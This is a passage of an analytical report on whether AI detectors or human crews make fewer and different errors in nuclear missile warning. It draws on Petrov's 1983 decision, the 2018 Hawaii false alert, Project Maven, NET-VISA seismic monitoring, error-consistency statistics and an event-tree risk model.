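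Missile warning crews face much rarer targets than Wolfe's volunteers did, since only about 1 in 1,200 tracks is real by the Space Force's count. It would still be wrong to assume that crews miss 30 percent of launches, because they are trained, they work in teams, and a large rocket's plume is much easier to see than a tool in a cluttered picture. A drill that contains many missiles in a short time will probably make a crew look better than it is on a quiet night, so using that drill to compare the crew with AI would be biased against the AI.

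### Petrov's one decision

People who want to keep humans in missile warning often cite Stanislav Petrov's decision to dismiss the Soviet false alarm of 1983. According to Messmer, Petrov doubted the alarm because the United States seemed unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and because he knew that the warning system was new and had not been tested much.

Both were good reasons. A real attack was less likely to start with so few missiles, and an immature system was more likely to report missiles when there were none. Suppose an officer would normally consider an alarm equally likely to be real or false. If only 1 real attack in 50 would start with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds that the attack is real are 1 to 25 instead of even. These numbers are invented, but whatever the true numbers are, an officer who discounts alarms that show few missiles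 will also discount a real attack that starts small.

Petrov's success provides almost no information about how often officers get such decisions right. If 95 out of 100 Soviet officers would have reported an attack, there was still a 5 percent chance that the officer on duty would not. So at 95 percent confidence, his decision rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. A different officer might have passed the warning on, and the procedure apparently required it, since Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol. The episode is therefore weak evidence for the crew as part of a designed system, because the system worked that night only when Petrov departed from its procedure.

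### The Hawaii alert

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the public a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The mistake started with a telephone call rather than a sensor. According to the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), as summarised by MPR News (2018), the night supervisor began an unannounced drill at 8:05 a.m., during a shift change, by calling the day shift's warning officers. The script wrongly included the words "This is not a drill", and one officer believed it and sent the alert. The FCC rejected the idea that the officer had accidentally picked the wrong item from a menu.

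The drill message also contained signs that it was a test. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, described the main human error as "a failure to hear and/or properly understand the instructions". It also found that a misunderstanding between the two supervisors left the drill without enough supervision, and that the agency let one person send a missile alert without a second officer's confirmation.

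According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency took 13 minutes to tell the public on social media that the alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the official alert channels. An intercontinental missile could have completed its flight in that time. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018), Nicole McGinnis of the FCC told the Senate that the delay had made a widespread panic worse. A comparison of crews with software should therefore include how quickly each corrects its mistakes as well as how often it makes them.

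It isn't clear that the Hawaii false alert should count as a human error. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* reports that the state's inquiry blamed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors". One investigator could record the same alert as an operator's mistake and another as a fault in the software or the procedures. If buyers attribute every such event to people, they will overestimate how much replacing them would help, because an AI connected to the same badly designed alert system could also act on a drill.

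Like Petrov's decision, the Hawaii alert is a single event, so it gives no error rate. Even a measured rate would apply only to the old procedure, because requiring a second officer's confirmation changes how often a single misunderstanding reaches the public.

### Soldiers and Project Maven

The best-known military comparison of people with image-recognition software comes from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and is used to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone and satellite imagery. In 2024 Bloomberg published figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses Maven. According to Nordot's account of those figures, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, or 30 percent in snow.

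These figures leave out false alarms, so they don't establish that people were better than Maven at telling tanks from other objects. Suppose the soldiers mistook 10 percent of other objects for tanks, and Maven only 1 percent. Under the assumptions used for the invented detector in the first section, Maven would then have been better at telling them apart. If engineers had lowered its threshold until its false alarm rate also reached 10 percent, it would have found about 90 percent of the tanks, more than the soldiers did.

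There is little reason to think Maven was very precise, at least at first. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, who found that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong. During one raid, however, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Human screeners weren't very reliable either. In a conversation published as *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes a team of five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

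Manson also says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were not yet suited to snow or tanks, and that engineers retrained them overnight on images of the Russian column outside Kyiv. The 30 percent score in snow may therefore have been mostly due to missing training data. That is still a real weakness, because a human analyst who has never seen a tank in snow can probably recognise one. But a score from before the retraining would be weak evidence of how well the software worked afterwards.

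Finding something that people missed can also lead to harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that during a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor says that he lost his right arm and his two friends were killed, and that all three were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. Missile warning also requires both detecting a launch and deciding whether it threatens anyone, and a good score on the first task doesn't imply a good score on the second.

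More recent public figures mainly cover speed and staffing. Defense One (2025) reported that the time from an object's appearance to its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 percent. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an exercise series in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven's software matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff. CSIS adds that performance has improved dramatically since then, but gives no error rates. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition, comes closest to a claim about accuracy. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the project's successes improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". The wording does not make clear whether the models have reached that level, and NGA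 gives no figures or test conditions.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. That is a reasonable objection to people who say it did, but casualty figures are a poor measure of a detector because they also depend on how many strikes commanders order and where. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified.

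### Earthquakes and nuclear tests

The best public measurements of analysts and machine learning on the same task come from nuclear test monitoring. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect secret nuclear explosions, but nearly everything they pick up is an earthquake. As in missile warning, people and software look for a very rare event among many natural ones, though the analysts have hours or days instead of minutes.

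Software first marks each signal that stands out at a station. A second program works out which signals came from the same event and produces an automatic list of events about six hours after the recordings. Analysts review this list, rejecting events that never happened, correcting others and adding ones the software missed. The official bulletin contains the events that enough stations recorded clearly, while a longer list also includes smaller ones that the analysts accepted.

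The older program for the second step, Global Association, dates from the 1990s and searches a grid of possible locations for combinations of signals that fit together. The organisation began developing its alternative, NET-VISA, after a 2009 workshop on machine learning. For each proposed event, NET-VISA calculates how likely the signals would be if the event were real and how likely they would be if they were noise or echoes of something else. It drops the event if noise or echoes are the more likely explanation. It learns many of these probabilities from the analysts' decisions and updates them each week using the latest 60 days of data.

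The organisation ran both programs on the same signals and compared each automatic list with the analysts' official bulletin. The first two rows of the table cover July 2018 to July 2019. The last three are estimates based on a slightly longer period, in which NET-VISA proposed about 1.16 times as many events worldwide.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the analysts' bulletin that the software had found | 69.75 percent | 86.36 percent |
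| Share of the software's events missing from the bulletin | 55.90 percent | 52.54 percent |
| Events proposed, for every 100 from Global Association | 100 | 116 |
| Of these, in the bulletin | 44 | 55 |
| Of these, not in the bulletin | 56 | 61 |

NET-VISA missed 14 percent of the bulletin's events instead of 30 percent. A smaller share of the events on its list were unmatched, but the list was longer, so the number of unmatched events rose by about 9 percent, giving analysts more events to read and reject. NET-VISA therefore had "fewer false alarms" as a share of its list but not in total.

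When the organisation's staff chose how much past data NET-VISA should learn from, they gave a missed event ten times the weight of a false one. By that weighting, finding 11 more real events easily outweighs adding 5 false ones. Under a rule that neither error may get worse, NET-VISA would pass if errors were measured as shares but fail if they were counted as totals.

Good scores on earthquakes don't show how NET-VISA would handle a nuclear test. During the evaluation, someone asked whether it would ignore an explosion in a place with no history of earthquakes, because it treats events there as less likely. For North Korea's 2013 test, the unusual location took 12.7 points off the event's score, but the sensor evidence easily outweighed this, and the total was still 821.5. There are few nuclear tests to check against. The older program detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and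 2017, but six successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39 percent.

So far, NET-VISA has supplemented the old process more than it has replaced it. Since January 2018, all the analysts have reviewed the older program's list first and then looked at the extra events NET-VISA proposes. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) tested a newer version in a full copy of the operational process, with a human analyst judging its performance. By September 2025 the organisation was adding NET-VISA's events to its standard automatic lists, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025). They were also working on a version that learns from five to ten years of data, to make its behaviour more consistent.

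### What the analysts had missed

The NET-VISA trials also checked the analysts' work. In one trial, two analysts re-examined three days of data that the normal review had already covered. Of the 116 events that NET-VISA had proposed but the longer reviewed list did not contain, they judged 42 (36 percent) to be real.

In 2013 the analysts accepted about 117 events a day, or about 350 in three days. If those three days were typical, another 42 real events would mean that the normal review had missed roughly 1 in 10. The true miss rate could be higher, because events that both the analysts and NET-VISA missed aren't counted. But only 6 of the 42 were clear enough for the official bulletin, so most of the misses were small events.

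The effect in daily use was smaller. In the 1,200 days after the analysts started using NET-VISA, they accepted 4.6 percent more events than in the 1,200 days before. If nothing else had changed, that would imply an earlier miss rate of about 4 percent. But the number of earthquakes varies from year to year, so this comparison doesn't necessarily contradict the trial.

An analyst's error rate also depends on workload. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) reports that after the magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra in December 2004, the software proposed so many events that normal review became impossible. The automatic list should therefore be short enough for analysts to handle, so a program may miss weak events partly because its designers set a high threshold to protect analysts' time. A large missile attack could similarly overload a warning crew, and a miss rate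 measured in an ordinary week would not include this effect.

### When the analysts' answers serve as the truth

Scoring NET-VISA against the reviewed list can also count real events that people missed as the software's false alarms. It would have done so for all 42 of those events before the two analysts took a second look.

Suppose there are 100 real events. Analysts find 90 of them and report nothing false. A machine finds 95, including 9 that the analysts missed, and also reports 5 false events. The machine therefore misses 5 percent of real events, while the analysts miss 10 percent. But if the machine is scored against the analysts' list, it misses 4 of 90 events and has 14 false alarms instead of 5, because the 9 real events that only it found are counted as false. No machine could beat the analysts on this test, because they are scored against their own list.

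Human-made labels can also make a machine look better than it is. If people and software both overlook the same faint event, the miss isn't counted against either. The risk is greater for a program that learns from analysts' decisions, because it may learn to overlook the same events they do. In the comparison from 2018 and 2019, analysts were already using NET-VISA's suggestions to build the bulletin it was scored against, which probably helped its score. But NET-VISA had also beaten the older program in a replay of data from 2013, when analysts worked without its suggestions.

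The best way to measure error rates is against a record that neither the analysts nor the software produced. For 2013, the organisation used earthquakes that the International Seismological Centre had confirmed and located to within 5 kilometres. The lists from the older software, NET-VISA and the analysts all contained 93 of these events. NET-VISA alone found another 93, while 8 appeared only on the analysts' list. The repeated 93 might be a misprint, but the organisation concluded that NET-VISA had recovered more of the confirmed events than either the older software or the analysts.

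Measured detection rates can be much lower when the reference list of events is more complete. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) tested an experimental successor called SIGVISA, which works directly from the recorded vibrations, against events from denser American regional networks. Global Association detected 6.4 percent of these events, NET-VISA 7.3 percent and SIGVISA 19.3 percent. These figures are much lower than those in the table mainly because the regional networks record many small earthquakes that a worldwide network wasn't built to detect. This reference was also incomplete, so some of SIGVISA's apparent false alarms may have been real earthquakes missing from it.

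Having people check every disagreement would also help, but it takes a lot of time. *International Data Centre* (2012) examined another automatic method, which proposed about 5,000 events. That was too many for analysts to review, so they checked a sample. Among 38 proposals with signals from six or seven stations, they found 11 new real events. Many researchers still use the reviewed bulletin because it already exists and is much more reliable than the automatic list. For example, *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) describes a newer classifier and labels each candidate by whether it appears in the experts' bulletin.

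The same problem may affect the Space Force's false-track filter, because the Space Force hasn't explained who decided which tracks in its operational logs were real. If the crews did, a faint launch that a crew had dismissed would appear in the logs as a false track, and removing it would count as a correct decision by the filter. "No real event discarded" would then mean only that the filter had kept every event the crews had recognised. Testers could check this for at least some launches by comparing the rejected tracks with radar records and launches that other countries had announced.

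## Whether AI errors differ in kind from human and legacy errors

Two detectors can have the same miss rate and still miss completely different missiles. Many critics of AI in missile warning care less about the rates than about the errors themselves, because they think learned models fail in stranger ways than crews or hand-written programs do. "Stranger" is too vague to test, but it covers at least six properties that testers could check:

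- Failure on unfamiliar inputs: does accuracy fall sharply on data unlike the training examples?
- High confidence when wrong: do wrong answers come with lower confidence than right ones?
- Vulnerability to deliberate deception: how much must an enemy change a signal to reverse the answer?
- Hidden reasons: can an engineer trace how the system reached its answer?
- Blindness to context: can the system use facts that aren't in the sensor data?
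- Identical mistakes: if one copy fails on an event, do the others fail on it too?

A weakness on this list counts against AI only if the program or crew it would replace does better.

### Scharre's argument about novelty

In January 2025 Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, argued against AI in nuclear command at a public debate in Washington. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, his main point was that machine learning needs examples, and there are none from a nuclear war. Scharre called AI systems "terrible at adapting to novelty" and said that they are "effectively blind" outside their training data. He would therefore expect one to fail in a nuclear crisis. He was especially worried that a warning model might perform so well in peacetime that crews stopped checking it, and then fail in the first real crisis. He added that driverless cars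 have driven into parked cars and fire trucks without warning, despite abundant training data.

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, disagreed. She thinks leaders should use any tool that speeds up pattern recognition, classification and the calculation of flight paths, because they would have so little time to decide.

Scharre and Mineiro were partly discussing different tasks. Routine launches provide plenty of examples for the tasks Mineiro listed, and a missile fired in a nuclear attack might look much like the same missile in a test. Unlike routine launches, an attack would involve hundreds of missiles at once, perhaps with some sensors jammed or destroyed. A filter that scores each track separately might still work, but software that combines all the tracks into an attack assessment might not. Scharre's argument is therefore much stronger for attack assessment than for removing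 false tracks.

He also made a comparison: "Humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't." Researchers have tested this, though not on missiles.

### How current systems handle unfamiliar inputs

Most image tests now contain little that is new to a model trained on much of the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six artificial distortions, such as covering an object with stickers or rebuilding the picture from small tiles. They asked 19 people and 58 vision models to sort the images into 16 categories. The best model was about as accurate as the best person on three distortions and far more accurate on the other three. People still beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion, but a few years earlier they had easily beaten models on such tests.

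This comparison slightly overstates the machines' performance because it picks the best of 58 models after the results are known, while a buyer has to choose one beforehand. One large model in the study was right on 99.8 percent of ordinary images but on only 24.6 percent of those with stickers. That result fits well with Scharre's warning about a good peacetime record.

General-purpose models have also improved at describing scenes, so the claim that no AI can do this well is out of date. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that recent models that handle both text and images describe complex scenes about as well as the top-ranked human describers. Older models did worse than the bottom-ranked humans.

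It is closer to the truth for narrow classifiers, which learn a single task from a limited set of examples, as the Space Force's false-track filter appears to do. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) studied small image networks that estimate values from charts. Their errors were much smaller than people's overall, but grew almost linearly with the distance between the test data and the training data, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.94 (1 would be a perfect straight line). *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) found that human accuracy varied less than model accuracy across types of distortion, and that people often did better than the models on heavily blurred images. Project Maven's poor score on tanks in snow fits this pattern.

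The close link between distance and error also suggests a safeguard. Software could measure how far each new track lies from its training examples and send the distant ones to the crew without classifying them. This would help only with the kinds of unfamiliarity that the measure picks up.

Hand-written programs don't have a better record. The Soviet software of 1983 mistook sunlight for missiles, and in October 1979 an American radar reported a rocket body in a decaying orbit as a launch. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that false launch reports could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Programmers can't write a rule for a situation that nobody has thought of. Crews have never seen a nuclear attack either, but they can reason about one, as Petrov did when he judged five missiles too few for a real attack.

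### Confidence, deception and hidden reasons

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a sign of doubt, but general-purpose models often give none. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same difficult science questions several times and treated consistent answers as a sign of confidence. Consistency was still high when both models chose the same wrong answer, averaging about 0.85 for OpenAI's model and 0.78 for Anthropic's on a scale up to 1, though there were only 12 such questions.

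Asking a model again is a weak check for images too. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models that listed the objects in an image tended to repeat their errors across attempts. On computer screens, a model that reviewed its own list confirmed true and false entries at almost the same rate. Telling the models not to miss anything had no measurable effect, and GPT-6.1's default reasoning setting added about 16 false entries per screen without reducing misses. By contrast, an operator can directly reduce a narrow classifier's misses by lowering its threshold.

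Engineers can also check a narrow classifier's confidence against past launches. If its scores are accurate, about nine in ten of the tracks it scores at 90 percent should be real. Past launches can't show whether the scores would stay accurate during a nuclear attack. Hand-written software may give no confidence score. In June 1980, for example, NORAD's faulty chip sent out random numbers as counts of attacking missiles with no confidence score. People can be confidently wrong too, like the officer in Hawaii who mistook a drill for a real attack.

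Deliberate deception is harder to compare. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. Crews don't have quite this weakness, but decoys have fooled human observers for centuries. An enemy who learned the brightness limit in a hand-written program could also try to keep a rocket's plume below it. To compute an adversarial change, an attacker usually needs the model, a close copy of it or many chances to test it. The attacker would also have to alter the plume or its surroundings, because they couldn't change the satellite's image data directly. Nobody appears to have published a test of such an attack on missile-warning software, so the size of the danger is unknown.

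A clearer objection to learned models is that their reasons are hidden. Lin explains that an engineer can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output, but an advanced learned model stores its rules in a vast set of numbers that people generally can't interpret. In practice, conventional programs can also be very hard to follow. According to GAO, NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in 1981. Some learned models are also fairly easy to read. If the false-track filter is a small decision tree that tests speed and altitude in turn, an engineer could read its rules directly, but the Space Force hasn't said what type of model it uses. A commander can ask an analyst for reasons, though people don't always know why they reached a judgement.

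### The training tape of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at America's missile warning centre showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) recounts that earlier false warnings had looked doubtful, but this one had all the signs of a strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD took eight minutes to reach its assessment. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false.

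Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the false attack warning came from simulation software that NORAD was testing.

Lin claims that an AI combining all the early-warning data would have been fooled, because a realistic simulation reproduces the sensor data of a real attack. Only someone who can look outside the data will realise that the attack is false. Training could make the problem worse. Developers would have to train the AI on simulated attacks, and it would learn to label data like those of November 1979 as an attack.

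Still, the claim depends on where the AI gets its data. The test data entered at NORAD's central computers, not at the satellites and radars. An AI that received only the output of those computers could not have detected the mistake. If it also had direct links to the sensors, it would have received no sign of an attack from them, and its designers could have programmed it to flag the disagreement. NORAD's crews had a similar check. When a launch was reported, the command director immediately contacted the sensor sites, according to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

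NORAD was already using a rule-based program, and it accepted the test data and generated the false alerts. A hand-written program for judging attacks would have failed in the same way if it had relied on the same computers. Programmers could have added a rule that no attack counts as real until the sensor sites confirm it, and engineers could have verified that the program always applied the rule. But they could apply the same rule to an AI by adding a separate program that blocks its output until the sites confirm the attack. The incident is therefore good evidence that both kinds of software need an outside check, but weak evidence that learned models handle context worse than hand-written ones. The crew did better than the software because it had other ways to find out what was happening.

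### Measuring whether errors coincide

Testers can measure how far a machine's errors resemble a crew's. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which shows whether two observers tend to go wrong on the same cases. It uses a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here two observers "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 1 if they err on exactly the same cases, 0 if their errors overlap as often as chance predicts, and negative if their errors overlap less often.

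Suppose an analyst and a model are each 95 percent accurate and agree on 97 percent of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of cases and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and kappa is (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. The two disagree on 3 percent of cases, so each errs alone on 1.5 percent. Since each has a 5 percent error rate, both are wrong together on the remaining 3.5 percent.

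| | Independent errors (kappa 0) | Similar errors (kappa 0.68) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25 percent | 93.5 percent |
| One right, one wrong | 9.5 percent | 3 percent |
| Both wrong | 0.25 percent | 3.5 percent |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but the pair is wrong together 14 times as often in the second. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently.

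Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but was 0.068 between a standard network and a person. Between two networks with quite different designs, it was 0.711. The networks apparently solved the task in much the same way, but differently from people.

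These images were designed to separate shape from texture, so they may exaggerate the gap. Kappa also falls when the two observers being compared differ in accuracy, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that this explains part of the low human–network score. In that paper's data, networks were about as consistent with one another (0.23) as two monkeys were (0.22), but somewhat less consistent with the monkeys (0.13).

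Newer models are much more accurate than older ones, but their errors don't seem more human-like. In the distortion tests by Li and colleagues, kappa between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Xu and colleagues found that no model was nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks, an older design, matched people fairly well on mildly distorted images, but their kappa with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur or random noise. Klein and colleagues recalculated earlier results with error margins and found that the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

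Kappa is difficult to use for missed launches because there are so few. Even with 400 trials, its 95 percent confidence interval is at least about 0.2 wide, and it widens as accuracy approaches 100 percent. If only one observer makes errors, kappa is zero, and if neither does, it is undefined. The Space Force's study, in which the filter discarded no real events, therefore can't show whether the filter and the crews would miss the same missiles. False tracks are plentiful, though, so the Space Force could measure whether the same ones get past the filter and fool crews.

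### Errors that different models share

Every copy of a learned model has the same weaknesses, but so does every copy of a hand-written program. Shared weaknesses therefore distinguish software from people more than they distinguish AI from the legacy system. A buyer might hope to avoid them by using models from different companies.

Checking one general-purpose language model against another catches fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve and make fewer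 errors, they may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

Taking a vote doesn't remove errors that the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the majority often outvoted it. If 15 models were each right only 75 percent of the time and made independent errors, the majority would be right on about 98 percent of questions.

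The same thing happens in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A second model can still help in some cases. *From Seeing to Reporting* found that a second model shares only part of the first one's tendency to make a particular error, so using it catches more errors than asking the first model again.

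None of these models was built to sort infrared tracks. The closest evidence for narrow classifiers comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who compared image networks trained on the same set of pictures. The most similar pair had a kappa of 0.793, though one had 121 layers and the other 18. Two contractors who train on the same archive of launches might likewise produce filters that miss the same missiles. Human analysts probably differ more from one another, but a crew shares training, screens and procedures.

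### What a crew can anticipate and what it can catch

If software makes mistakes that no person would make, crews will find them harder to anticipate. An analyst who knows that sunlit cloud can look like a plume can watch for it, but has no similar sense of when a learned model will fail. Crews can learn from experience where a model tends to fail, though a yearly upgrade might change that pattern just as they become familiar with it.

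Yet a crew can catch such mistakes more easily, because it is less likely to make them itself. The table shows that if the errors are independent, the analyst and the model are both wrong on 1 case in 400, compared with 1 in 29 when kappa is 0.68. But they disagree roughly three times as often, and someone has to settle each disagreement. The benefit disappears if the crew defers to the software.

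People may not notice when they have lost this protection. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, in which a person treats agreement with an AI as independent confirmation. In the table's second column, an analyst who made this mistake would expect an answer shared with the AI to be wrong about 1 time in 360, when it would actually be wrong 1 time in 28. The false-track filter could create this problem if it learned from the crews' own decisions.

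Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI without knowing exactly how good it is. If the AI's estimates follow the truth to at least some known degree, and its errors are unrelated or opposite to the person's, some way of using it is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively related, the guarantee holds only under this condition:

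covariance of the two errors < (minimum covariance of the AI's estimate with the truth) × (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise)

For example, suppose the minimum covariance with the truth is 0.5. If half the variation in the person's estimates is noise, the person's and the AI's errors can have a covariance of up to 0.25 before the guaranteed benefit disappears. If only a tenth is noise, the limit is 0.05. So the better a crew already is, the less its errors can overlap with the AI's.

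In the forecasting and social science data that Byun and Wilder examined, human and AI errors were positively correlated. Asking the AI to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. The low kappas for images came from a different kind of task, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Classifying a track is more like recognising an object, where machine errors tend to be unlike human ones, but the AI may well repeat the crew's mistakes when judging an adversary's intent, which is closer to forecasting.

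### Reproducing and repairing faults

Defenders of AI can reply that a strange error need not happen twice, because engineers can replay the recorded data, find the cause and correct every copy of the software. By contrast, nobody can rerun the morning of the Hawaii alert with the same officer, and what one analyst learns doesn't automatically reach the others.

The false alerts of June 1980 support this reply. The faulty part failed again three days later during testing, and engineers traced the problem to a 46-cent chip, according to GAO. NORAD then added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the incoming data. It also stopped testing its communication lines with blank attack warnings, in which a fault could insert a false missile count.

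The 1979 incident shows that this doesn't always work, even with hand-written software. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the exact failure "could not be replicated". He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million so that test data would no longer run on the live computers. This prevented a repeat without a full explanation. But GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, said that false events had still not stopped.

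A learned model is easier to investigate in one way, because engineers can usually save the exact model and input and run them again. Repairing it can be harder. Retraining adjusts the numbers that the model uses for every input, so fixing one error can create others. When Li and colleagues retrained a large vision model on their distortions, its accuracy on images with stickers rose from 24.6 to 67.4 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.8 to 99.2 percent, quadrupling the error rate. That may be worthwhile for photographs, but a warning filter that missed four times as many routine launches would probably be unacceptable. Changing hand-written code can also cause new faults, though engineers have a better chance of seeing which other parts of the program a change affects.

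Someone also has to notice an error before engineers can fix it. Crews reject false tracks every day and can save each one as a test case. Missed launches are harder to notice because they may leave no trace. If a fault first appeared during a nuclear attack, engineers might never get the chance to fix it.

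## Whether a more accurate component makes a safer warning system

When warning software makes an error, the crew, the other sensors and finally the leader can still catch it. A new detector can make fewer errors than the old one and still make a false warning more likely to reach the leader. This happens if the crew checks its warnings less carefully, or if it makes safeguards that used to fail separately more likely to fail together.

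### One weaker branch

The invented event tree for a fixed limit on risk began with one false threat a year. Automatic correction, the crew and a second type of sensor each let 1 false threat in 100 through, and the leader acted on 1 in 10 of those that remained, giving a risk of 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Suppose the crew comes to trust its AI so much that it lets through half the false threats that automatic correction has missed, instead of 1 in 100. The yearly risk becomes:

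1 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000005

That is 5 in 1,000,000, or fifty times as high. A false warning would reach the leader about once every 20,000 years instead of once every 1,000,000 years.

To make up for this, the AI would have to produce false threats fifty times less often, or once every 50 years. An 80 percent cut, like the one the Space Force reported for false tracks, would leave the risk ten times higher than before. In general, if an AI divides the number of false threats by k, the system becomes safer only if the crew's failure rate rises less than k-fold. An 80 percent cut makes k equal to 5, so the benefit would disappear if the crew's failure rate rose from 1 percent to 5 percent.

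A system's accuracy probably affects how much people trust it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making a component more accurate may therefore lower one probability in the event tree but raise another.

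### An experiment modelled on Petrov

A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. For each crisis they had 1 minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

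One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but the experimenter had manipulated it. In the four practice crises, one of these groups saw only sensible assessments, while the other saw one clearly unreasonable alarm. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

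| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8 percent |
| AI with a perfect record | 31.4 percent |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1 percent |

In the fifth crisis, both AIs gave the same bad advice, but the people whose AI had the worse record made the better decision. Having seen it fail before, they apparently went back to the indicators. Trainers could stage such failures in drills without making the real software worse.

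The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, so the main result comes from about 11 people launching in one group and 3 in another. The difference is 23 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 18. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiment can't separate trust in machines from trust in any adviser.

The thesis also ran the crises on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without an AI adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the adviser that had a perfect record, GPT-3.5 launched in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4 in 4. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but they show that a second AI is not automatically an independent check on the first.

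The result for people supports the worry about trust, but not a fifty-fold rise in risk. The AI with the perfect record made launches 3.6 times as common. If the crew's failure rate in the event tree also rose 3.6-fold, an AI that cut false threats by 80 percent would still reduce total risk by almost 30 percent.

### Cadets, soldiers and doctors

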